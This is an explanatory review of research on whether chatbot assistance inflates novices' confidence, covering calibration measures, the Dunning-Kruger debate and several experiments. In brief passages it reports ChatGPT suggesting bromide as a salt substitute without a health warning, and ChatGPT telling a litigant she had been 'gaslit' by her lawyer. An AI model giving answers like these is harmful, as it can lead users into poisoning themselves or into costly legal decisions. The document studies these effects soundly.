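# Does AI Assistance Make Novices Overconfident in Medicine, Law, Finance and Biology?

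## What overconfidence means and what is being claimed

Overconfidence is the belief that one's knowledge, results or standing are better than they are. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with quizzes. It has become a more pressing concern because people now take medical, legal, financial and scientific problems to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which produce fluent answers on almost any subject. *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Hansen) cites a survey by The Mesothelioma Center in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check their symptoms. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies flagged AI writing in more than 18% of US court filings by people who represent themselves. Many of these users are novices, meaning they have no training or practical experience in the domain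 in question, however skilled they are elsewhere. The worry is that chatbots leave them believing they are more competent than they are.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one such user, a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him. He had studied nutrition in college, noticed that the literature dealt only with cutting out sodium, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride, the other component of salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in the hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, compared with a normal maximum of about 7.

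He was evidently sure enough to eat bromide for three months. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. He may have read something similar and become certain for other reasons. Nobody knows how sure he would have been after an afternoon of web searches, or whether he was trusting the chatbot or what he had learned about nutrition in college. Only experiments can separate these possibilities, and they need a definition of overconfidence that yields a number.

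### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is believing one's result is better than it is. For example, a person who answers 20 questions and guesses that 17 are correct, when only 13 are, has overestimated by four. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one does better than other people. Overprecision is being surer that an answer is right than one's accuracy justifies. To test for it, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Fewer than half of these ranges contain the true figure.

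To measure all three at once, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz a student divided 100% of probability among the eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, and did the same for the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The students earned most by reporting their honest best guess: all the probability on the correct score paid $2, and all of it on a wrong score paid nothing. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the score a student expected. Overestimation is that figure minus the actual score. The formula for overplacement is

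(own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score),

so a student who really is better than others, and knows it, gets a zero. Overprecision is a spread of probabilities narrower than the student's accuracy warrants.

On hard quizzes the students overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 but believing they had scored 1.50. On easy ones they slightly underestimated their scores, averaging 8.86 but believing they had scored 8.64. Errors in placement, meaning how people compared themselves with others, went in the opposite direction. People wrongly thought they were worse than others at hard tasks and better than others at easy ones.

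Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have only a rough hunch about how they did, so they sensibly pull the hunch toward what they expected beforehand:

estimate = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × hunch,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the hunch gets less reliable. Suppose a novice expects to get 10 of 20 legal questions right, really gets 4, and has a hunch of 4. With α at 0.25 the estimate is 5.5, an overestimate of 1.5 with no vanity involved.

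Medical and legal questions are hard for novices, so some overestimation is to be expected even without AI. A chatbot could reduce it by making the questions easier, but the model, which predates chatbots, suggests a way for it to grow instead. A user who thinks highly of the chatbot may expect 18 correct answers. If the true score and the user's hunch are both 13, the estimate is about 14 when α, the weight on the prior expectation, is 0.25. But someone who did little of the work has a poor hunch about how it went. Raising α to 0.6 to allow for that brings the estimate to 16.

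Most studies ask people after each question how likely their answer is to be right, rather than asking them to estimate their total score. Moore and Healy object that this mixes two errors. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is both overrating their performance on that question and too certain of a belief. Asking for a total score as well helps separate the two, so Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) collected both measures in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*.

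### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Confidence ratings for individual questions are still useful because they let researchers check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence level. If a well-calibrated person gives 100 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 70 will be correct.

Suppose a novice, Ana, answers ten medical questions, says she is 80% sure of each, and gets five right. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points, the gap between her stated confidence and her accuracy. On a graph of accuracy against stated confidence, perfect calibration is the diagonal line where the two are equal, and Ana's point is 30 points below it. With only ten answers, luck could play a part, though not a large one, because someone whose answers each had an 80% chance of being right would get five or fewer right only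 about 3% of the time.

Ana is also equally sure of every answer, so her confidence doesn't help her tell which five to check. The 30 points do not capture this. She lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident in one's right answers than in one's wrong ones. Two more invented novices, who also get five out of ten right, show that this ability is distinct from calibration.

| | Confidence in the five right answers | Confidence in the five wrong answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
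|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 points |
| Ben | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| Caro | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

Ben is as overconfident as Ana on average, but he would benefit from taking his five least certain answers to a doctor. Caro is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which half of her answers is wrong. She might be wise to suspend judgment, declining to answer because she does not know enough. Quizzes that require an answer to every question cannot record that choice.

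Researchers measure sensitivity by how closely confidence tracks correctness from one answer to the next. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out this approach. A common statistic is meta-d′, which builds on d′, a standard measure of how well a person tells right options from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own performance would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If it equals the person's actual d′, the ratings used all the information the person had. If it is lower, they used only some of it. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called metacognitive efficiency, takes skill into account. This matters because sensitivity tends to rise with skill, so anything that improves performance may also improve sensitivity without making people better judges of themselves.

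### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Public discussion of AI and overconfidence tends to cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate their results most and high scorers estimate theirs accurately or too low. The effect goes back to *Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which tested people on humor, grammar and logic. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to a "dual burden", in which people who lack a skill make mistakes and also cannot see them. For example, the skill needed to write a grammatical sentence is also the skill needed to recognize one.

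Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight into their own ability. One reason is regression to the mean. Any test score contains some luck, and the bottom quarter on a given day includes people who were unlucky that day. If researchers judge self-estimates against that same score, bad luck counts as overestimation. Another reason is that people generally rate themselves as better than average. If everyone guesses the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, truly at about the 12th, guesses 53 points too high, and the top quarter, truly at about the 88th, guesses 23 points too low. This produces the Dunning-Kruger graph even though neither group has more insight than the other. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that the scale has limits, so a person who scores near zero has hardly any room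 to guess too low.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, directly tested the dual burden. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more with a confidence rating after each. Measuring skill on separate puzzles keeps regression to the mean small. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error in guessing one's rank. But the poor performers were less confident than the good ones, as they should have been, and their metacognitive efficiency was no lower, meaning they had worse information but used it about as well. The pattern came overwhelmingly from their low scores.

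Dunning had answered an earlier version of the criticism that year in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). He pointed to a study that sorted economics students by their previous grades instead of by the exam they were judging, in which the effect was smaller but still present. He also cited two studies with over 3,500 respondents each, where the best-fitting statistical model was one in which poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. In another of his examples, which doesn't use quartiles, 36 of 95 medical students learning resuscitation failed a test, and only three of those 36 knew it before they saw themselves on video. In a parallel dispute, Gignac and Zajenkowski found in 2020 that people misjudge their own intelligence equally at every level of intelligence. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes that finding to the way they recoded the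 answers.

The experiment by McIntosh and colleagues is the better test of the mechanism because they measured insight trial by trial, but it covers only one kind of puzzle and one university-educated sample. Nobody in the dispute denies that low scorers overrate themselves. As Dunning says, the misjudgment is real, and a medical student who fails but expects a B− is a problem, whatever the cause.

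For AI, this dispute matters mainly as a warning about evidence. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that the popular claim that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect is too coarse, because AI changes several things at once that the familiar graph assumes move together. A chatbot that brings everyone's score to about the same level will also flatten the graph arithmetically, even if nobody's self-knowledge improves. So a flatter Dunning-Kruger curve among AI users would not by itself show better self-knowledge, nor would a steeper one prove that AI had made unskilled people less aware of their limits.

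### Which competence, which confidence, and compared with what

"More competent than they are" is ambiguous when a chatbot does part of the work. It could refer to assisted performance, which is what a person achieves while using the AI, or to unaided competence, which is what the same person can do or explain without it. The two can move in opposite directions, as in a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that Koch describes, in which 994 students practiced mathematics, some of them with AI tutors. Students who used a plain version of GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on later tests without AI. A tutor that made students work out their reasoning before it gave answers did much less harm. This result concerns skill, not beliefs about skill, but it shows why beliefs about assisted performance and unaided competence need to be measured separately.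 A student could judge their practice sessions correctly and still overestimate how well they will do on an exam without AI.

Which of the two matters depends on the situation. Someone filling in a tax form at home can keep the chatbot open, but a person answering a judge's questions or handling a flask in a laboratory often has to rely on what they know.

Confidence in an answer also differs from confidence in oneself. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a pharmacist misread a label has trusted a wrong answer without overestimating their own medical knowledge. Chatbot users may make the same mistake. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and people can do this while feeling ignorant of the subject. Concluding from the answer that one now understands the subject is different. That would resemble the illusion of explanatory depth, the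 belief that one understands how something works, which shrinks when one has to explain it.

The case Kalish describes could be read either way. According to the insurer Nippon Life, which is suing OpenAI, a woman named Graciela Dela Torre wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She allegedly uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it replied that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and, on Nippon's account, filed more than 60 documents written with ChatGPT. She may have come to think of herself as a capable litigant, or she may have thought ChatGPT was a better lawyer than the one she had. The court papers would look much the same in either case, but a warning about the chatbot's errors would address the second belief and do little about the first.

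The two kinds of confidence can work against each other. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which Koch reviews, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

Then there is the comparison group. To say that AI makes people overconfident is to say that they would have been less so otherwise, and "otherwise" needs filling in. Some experiments compare AI users with people who get no help. Others use an internet-only control, a group that may search the web but not use a language model. Here are invented results for three groups of novices on a 20-question health quiz:

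| | Correct answers | Own guess | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Internet only | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Chatbot | 13 | 17 | 4 |

The chatbot doubles overestimation compared with no help but adds none compared with the internet, so any harm comes from easy access to information, which people had long before chatbots. The chatbot still provides uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what they could do with other resources, usually the internet. In the table, the uplift is three more correct answers. Most people in rich countries would otherwise use the internet, so the internet-only comparison is the relevant one for judging whether chatbots have made overconfidence worse. That comparison is also more expensive to run, and keeping AI out of the internet-only group is harder because a web search can now return AI-written text.

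A rise in confidence is not necessarily a rise in overconfidence. Suppose Ana, without help, is 50% sure of her answers and right 20% of the time. With a good chatbot she is 85% sure and right 80% of the time. Her confidence has risen by 35 points, but her overconfidence has fallen from 30 points to 5. She is better calibrated, so it would be wrong to call this a harm. If she trusts a worse chatbot just as much and is right only 40% of the time, her overconfidence is 45 points. The only difference between the two cases is the chatbot's accuracy. This is why the age of the model in an experiment matters a great deal. The man who ate bromide, for example, had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

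### The claim in five premises

Given these distinctions, the claim that AI assistance makes novices overconfident breaks into five separate premises. Evidence for one is often presented as if it supported all five.

1. Using AI raises confidence. Only a comparison can show this, since people who seek out a chatbot may have been surer of themselves to begin with.

2. Confidence rises more than results do. Here confidence turns into overconfidence, and an experiment has to record both what people achieved and what they believed they achieved. Studies that report only trust or satisfaction cannot speak to it.

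3. The extra confidence attaches to one's own knowledge and not only to the answer. If this is false, novices have a problem with trusting a tool, which better tools could largely solve. If it is true, the inflated belief can outlast the conversation and follow them into situations where there is no chatbot.

4. This holds for novices in medicine, law, finance and biology. Much of the direct evidence comes from elsewhere. Fernandes and colleagues, for instance, used problems from the admission test for US law schools, which call for logical reasoning and no knowledge of law. Koch counts the narrow range of tasks among the main limits of the research.

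5. People act on it in harmful ways. One in three of the Americans who, in the survey that Hansen cites, had used AI to check symptoms said they would skip or delay medical care if AI told them it was unnecessary. Saying so is some way short of doing it, and a person who skips an appointment they did not need has lost nothing. To show harm, a study has to follow people to the decision, and know what they would have decided without the chatbot.

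## Judging one's own score after working with AI

Fernandes and colleagues ran the best-known test of the first two premises, that AI raises confidence and that it raises confidence more than it improves results ("AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", *Computers in Human Behavior*). People who used the chatbot overrated themselves, but so did people who worked without it, and by about the same amount. News coverage nevertheless presented the study as evidence that chatbots make people overrate themselves.

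### Twenty law-school admission questions

In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem. Participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem and could copy the problem with a button. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At the end, they guessed how many of the 20 they had solved "using the AI".

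Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without help, so ChatGPT seems to have raised scores by about 3.5. Participants guessed their own score at 16.50 on average, about 3.5 too high (the paper rounds this to four). Nobody scored above 16, so the average guess was higher than the best result.

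GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it. Fernandes and colleagues note that 55% of participants beat that average, but 59 of those 136 people scored exactly 14, only 0.35 points above it. Most participants seem to have added little of their own. 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, for example by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Of the 11,944 prompts participants sent, only 3,074 were left after the researchers removed those that largely copied the problem.

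Participants seem to have overestimated their scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. Before starting, they expected to solve 15.96 problems with its help. Afterwards, they thought it would have solved 17.74 on its own, four more than it really did. Their final guess at their own score was higher than they had first expected, so on Moore and Healy's account their sense of how well they had done must also have been too high. Even after working through 20 problems with the chatbot, they did not sense that about a third of their answers were wrong.

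Their estimates of how many problems they would have solved without the chatbot were almost the same before the task (11.64) and after it (11.61). This is weak evidence against the third premise, that people's extra confidence is confidence in their own knowledge, but only an experiment that takes the AI away can test it properly.

### What the group without AI believed

Study 1 took its comparison group from another team, and its participants had no financial reason to guess their scores carefully. For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 new people, gave half ChatGPT and the other half no help, and promised a bonus for guessing close to their true score, which they ultimately paid to everyone. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

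| | With GPT-4o (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own guess, out of 20 | 17.13 | 13.62 | +3.51 |
| Actual score | 13.31 | 9.71 | +3.60 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86% | 78% | +8 points |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83% | 73% | +10 points |

AI raised people's guesses by about 3.5 questions, but it raised their scores by about as much. People overestimated their scores by about a tenth of a question less with AI than without it, and the paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.8 questions either way. AI could therefore have made people overestimate a little more or a little less, but it can't account for most of the 3.8-point gap between guesses and scores. The bonus doesn't seem to have made people more careful, since AI users in Study 1 were off by 3.5 points without one.

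AI users were, if anything, less overconfident about individual answers. They were about 85% sure and right 67% of the time, a gap of roughly 18 points. People without AI were about 75% sure and right 49% of the time, a gap of roughly 27 points. These confidence figures are the averages in the table, weighted by the share of right and wrong answers. Metacognitive sensitivity was about the same in both groups, at 62% with AI and 61% without. The paper measures it as the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means no insight.

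The same figures can also support a case against AI. The average AI user got 6.7 problems wrong and believed 2.9 were wrong, or 43% of the true number. The average person without AI got 10.3 wrong and believed 6.4 were, or 62%. AI users made fewer mistakes but suspected a smaller share of them. That share may matter more than the gap in points for someone who decides from a general impression whether to have their work checked.

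The comparison has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too fast. It is unclear which way this biases the result, because someone who rushed through 20 logic problems may or may not have known how badly they did.

Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, mentions that half of the participants worked without AI but gives neither their scores nor their guesses of those scores. A reader would naturally conclude that ChatGPT caused the overestimation.

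### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect vanish?

Robin Welsch, the professor who led the work, says in the same press release that the Dunning-Kruger effect "vanishes" with AI. The raw figures from Study 1 do not clearly support this.

| Actual score in Study 1 | People | Average guess | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower (average 10.8) | 110 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
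| 16 | 22 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

In Study 2, AI users who scored in the bottom quarter still overestimated their own scores more than those in the top quarter, though the difference was about half as large as among people without AI.

The claim that the effect vanished rests on a statistical model. Fernandes and colleagues built it to meet the critics' objections about luck and a general tendency to guess high. The model gives each person a hidden skill θ and treats both the score and the guess as draws from that skill:

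actual score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

guessed score ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b) / σ))

Φ converts skill, θ, into the probability of getting a question right, so θ = 0 means 50%. The bias b shifts a whole group's guesses upward. When σ, which the researchers call metacognitive noise, is above 1, it pulls guesses toward the middle. (The full version also allows for people who guess a perfect 20.) The researchers count a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

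A larger σ widens the gap between weak and strong people's overestimates. With the values estimated for the Study 2 group without AI (b = 0.75 and σ = 1.53), a weak person with θ = −1 would solve about 3.2 problems and guess 8.7, an overestimate of 5.5. A strong person with θ = 1 would solve 16.8 and guess 17.5, an overestimate of only 0.7. With σ = 1 and the same b, the overestimates would be 4.9 and 2.4. They still differ because a strong person has less room to guess too high.

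The effect disappeared among AI users in the sense that their σ was not distinguishable from 1. It was 1.01 in Study 1 and 1.13 in Study 2, compared with 1.78 in the sample from Jansen and colleagues and 1.53 in Study 2's group without AI.

The model also estimated the bias b, and the effect of AI on it differed between the two studies. In Study 1, b was 0.45 for AI users and 0.23 for the borrowed sample, so AI appeared to double it. In Study 2, b was 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, with no clear difference. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the smaller sample in Study 2. But Study 2 is the better comparison, since both of its groups answered at the same time, under the same rules and for the same bonus.

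AI users' guesses correlated with their scores at only 0.32 in Study 1 and 0.34 in Study 2, so a σ close to 1 does not mean that they knew how they had done. A more likely explanation for the σ is that they differed little in skill. If every AI user had the same two-in-three chance of getting each problem right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.1 questions. The actual figure in Study 2 was 2.4, compared with 3.6 for people without AI. People who copy answers from the same chatbot have nearly the same chance of getting each problem right. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made participants "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

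### Koch's alternative to the steeper curve

Koch generalizes from this flattening. The Dunning-Kruger graph has only competence and confidence, but Koch tracks four variables: the quality of what a person produces, how much they understand, how good they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their results. Without tools, a novice's essay reads like a novice's essay, but a chatbot can make the four variables diverge, which Koch calls "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling".

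Koch's model applies when output improves much more than understanding and people update their opinion of themselves from the output. Their self-assessment then rises about as much as their output, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve. Koch expects people with another source of information about their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback, to resist the effect, and people who judge themselves by how polished the output looks to be most prone to it.

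The Aalto data fit the second condition almost exactly, since output in Study 2 rose by 3.60 questions and self-assessment by 3.51. Understanding is harder to judge, because nobody tested the AI users without the AI. The third condition holds only in its weaker form, since the gap between guess and score barely changed. Koch nevertheless captions a diagram of the Aalto result with the claim that the gap widens with AI, and elsewhere describes the match between confidence and competence as deteriorating. Study 2 shows neither. The match may deteriorate if competence means what people can do alone, but Aalto did not make that comparison. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, another theoretical article, likewise warns that AI can improve the product more than it improves the user's understanding.

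### Newer models and other tasks

The Aalto experiments have limits that matter for novices with medical or legal problems. The test problems needed no professional knowledge. Participants had to use ChatGPT on every problem, including ones they might have preferred to solve alone, and the model dates from May 2024. The comparison group had no help, not even a web search, so the experiments cannot show whether a chatbot affects people differently from a search engine.

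In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up with a newer model, giving 559 people ten LSAT-style problems. Those who saw only GPT-5's final answers thought they had solved 7.92 problems on average, but had solved 6.18. They overestimated their scores by 17 percentage points, close to the 19 points in Study 2. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the overestimate.

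This study is also a weaker test of a better model than it sounds, because the researchers chose the ten problems so that the AI alone got exactly five right, partly to leave room for error. The chatbot was therefore less accurate on these problems than GPT-4o had been on the original 20. Participants did better than the AI alone, averaging more than six.

The most informative thing about this follow-up is how little the guesses moved. A second group read the full reasoning of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, before its answer, and a third saw a short summary of GPT-5's reasoning. The full-reasoning group scored only 5.46, yet guessed 7.91. The summary group scored 6.11 and guessed 8.07. In all three groups a person's guess was almost unrelated to their score, with correlations of 0.10 or less. People seem to have settled on about eight out of ten whatever happened. (The low score of the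 full-reasoning group is harder to interpret, since they had a different model and had to press a button to see its answer.)

If people who use a chatbot habitually guess that they scored about 80%, they will be overconfident when the chatbot is right half the time, roughly correct when it is right 80% of the time, and too modest when it is nearly always right. This kind of overestimation should shrink on problems that current models solve easily, even if people get no better at judging themselves. It would remain on problems that the models get wrong, and users may have no way of telling which those are.

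Results on other tasks are mixed. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study in several countries, compared how often people believed their AI-assisted solutions with how often the solutions were correct. Belief exceeded correctness by 9.5 percentage points on the first problem, 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. The paper's explanation is that fluent AI output increases overconfidence. But if the later problems were harder, the pattern also matches that of Moore and Healy's students, who overestimated their scores on hard trivia quizzes without using AI.

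Some students have underestimated their scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI predicted that they would get 37.2% on a test and those without it predicted 37.8%, but the average was 51.2%. Experience with AI made students' estimates of its benefit more accurate. Those without access expected it to add 25.5 points to their score, while those with access expected 3.0, close to the measured effect of 3.9. By contrast, the Aalto participants rated ChatGPT's solo score higher after working with it than before.

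Studies of what people think they can do without AI have also not found that practicing with it inflates their estimates. Prediction errors did not differ between conditions among the 704 people in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students with unrestricted use of a chatbot were overconfident less often than those without AI. Ballotti (2026), in *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, found that students with constant access to AI predicted lower scores for themselves. Novices working on biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) were overconfident, but the AI group was less so.

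By contrast, *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) concludes that handing mental work to an AI makes people's confidence match their accuracy less well. This finding concerns how much work a person hands over, so it may not conflict with averages across everyone who had access to a chatbot.

The idea that chatbot users are simply more confident people is less certain outside quizzes. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and to rate their confidence in their own planning before and after. In their first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from GPT-4. Those who asked for it started out less confident in themselves, and self-confidence grew only among those who declined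 it. Among those who asked, the more confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans, though advice roughly doubled completeness overall, from 27% to 55% of the steps in a model answer.

A second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to work with or without advice and found no overall difference in self-confidence between the two groups. Colombatto and colleagues summarize it as showing that advice boosts self-confidence, but the evidence for that is thin. Confidence after the task followed confidence before it less closely in the advised group (a slope of 0.68, against 0.79 for the rest), a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). People who relied more on the advice reported more confidence in themselves, but they chose how much to rely on it, so this doesn't show that the advice raised their confidence. When everyone then planned a last event without advice,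 having had advice earlier made no difference to how confident they felt.

Researchers rarely collect the data that would settle this. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviews ten years of studies on AI and language learning, a field with a strong interest in whether learners know their own level. Only one of these studies measured whether learners' judgments matched their performance. In *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, Fisman and Wang (2026) registered a field experiment that would randomly assign people to AI help, help from another person, or no help, and measure how competent they think they are. The comparison with human help is useful because good answers from a knowledgeable friend might inflate people's sense of their own competence just as much. The registry listed the trial as still in development.

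### People who say they understand AI

The most quoted result from Aalto concerns AI literacy. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reported in its headline that heavier users are more likely to overestimate their abilities, and Welsch said in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the experiments did not measure how much people used AI or directly test what they knew about it. Participants rated their own technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and practical skill with it on a 31-item questionnaire.

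People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. They guessed higher scores but did not do better on the test (the correlations with actual score were −0.06 and −0.04). A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people, and the correlations with critical appraisal and practical skill were weaker. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding higher were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

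A simple explanation is that people who rate themselves highly on one form also do so on the next. Testing this would require giving the group without AI the same questionnaire, to see whether self-described experts overestimate their unaided scores too. Fernandes and colleagues did not do this, though they acknowledge that self-reported literacy has the same problem as any other self-assessment.

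Two later studies found a similar pattern. The 2026 follow-up used a different questionnaire, which asked how carefully people plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who reported doing this more tended to overestimate their scores more, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18. *Sure Enough to Share* (2026) tested how well people judge AI-generated videos, and found that higher AI literacy went with more overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Participants with higher AI literacy did perform better, but their self-ratings rose by more than their performance. Frequent AI use also predicted overconfidence, though less strongly. This gives some support to the Live Science headline, which was about a different study.

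Questionnaires of this kind are poor measures of knowledge, so it remains unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people overconfident. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI-literacy scales, 13 of which ask people to rate themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor how well they did on a science task. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found that self-reported literacy does not match objectively tested literacy. A course on where chatbots fail might well improve people's judgment, and the Aalto results do not rule that out. They do suggest that a user's claim to be good with AI is a poor reason to trust their estimate of how well they did.

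## Confidence when the AI is wrong

In the Aalto experiments, GPT-4o did better on its own than people did without it, so most people who copied ChatGPT's answers were making a sensible choice, and it was reasonable for them to feel surer. Experiments with good advice therefore can't show whether people's confidence still matches their accuracy, because someone who weighs every answer and someone who accepts everything will both end up mostly right and fairly confident. When the advice is bad, the careful person should catch some of the errors, or at least feel less sure, while the credulous one notices nothing.

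Tests that include bad AI advice can show whether people tell good advice from bad, but not how overconfident they are in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### Wrong answers by design

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot that, without their knowledge, was wrong about half the time. The 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, on any puzzle. Instructions chosen at random for each puzzle made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

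Study 1 had 359 participants in a laboratory, and 238 of them could use the chatbot. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and took its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Accuracy is a fairer measure. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right on puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong.

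At the end, people with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0% on average, and those without it at 65.3%. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, its users got roughly 51% of the puzzles right. The chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about 5, so overconfidence grew from roughly 20 points to 26. At Aalto, confidence and accuracy had risen together. Confidence fell by only about one point for each additional puzzle the chatbot got wrong, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

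In Study 3, 450 people online rated their confidence after every puzzle. They were 82.2% sure with the chatbot available and 77.5% sure on the one puzzle they had to solve without it. Their confidence did not detectably differ between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong, which is the clearest sign in the three experiments that confidence did not reliably follow accuracy. Overconfidence rose by only about a point, however, because accuracy also rose, from about 53% to 56%. More confident answers were still more likely to be right, with the odds rising 22% for every extra 10 points of confidence.

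Shaw and Nave interpret the results with a theory that adds AI, which they call "System 3", to the division of thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They distinguish two ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the answer and stops deliberating. To measure the two, they looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. Over all the experiments, people followed the wrong answer in 73% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 20%, people rejected it and found the right answer, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

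The count of surrenders is based on outcomes, so it doesn't measure how hard anyone thought. A person who checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who pasted in the answer. Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles make these two people hard to tell apart because their wrong answers often seem right on a quick check. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better-informed system can be the best choice, and their participants had no way to know about the hidden instructions.

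In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong AI answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test had much lower odds of following a wrong answer in Study 1, but not in Study 2. The link with trust appeared in both studies.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% against 75%). The time limit mainly made them worse at solving the puzzles themselves, with 33% accuracy without the chatbot, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

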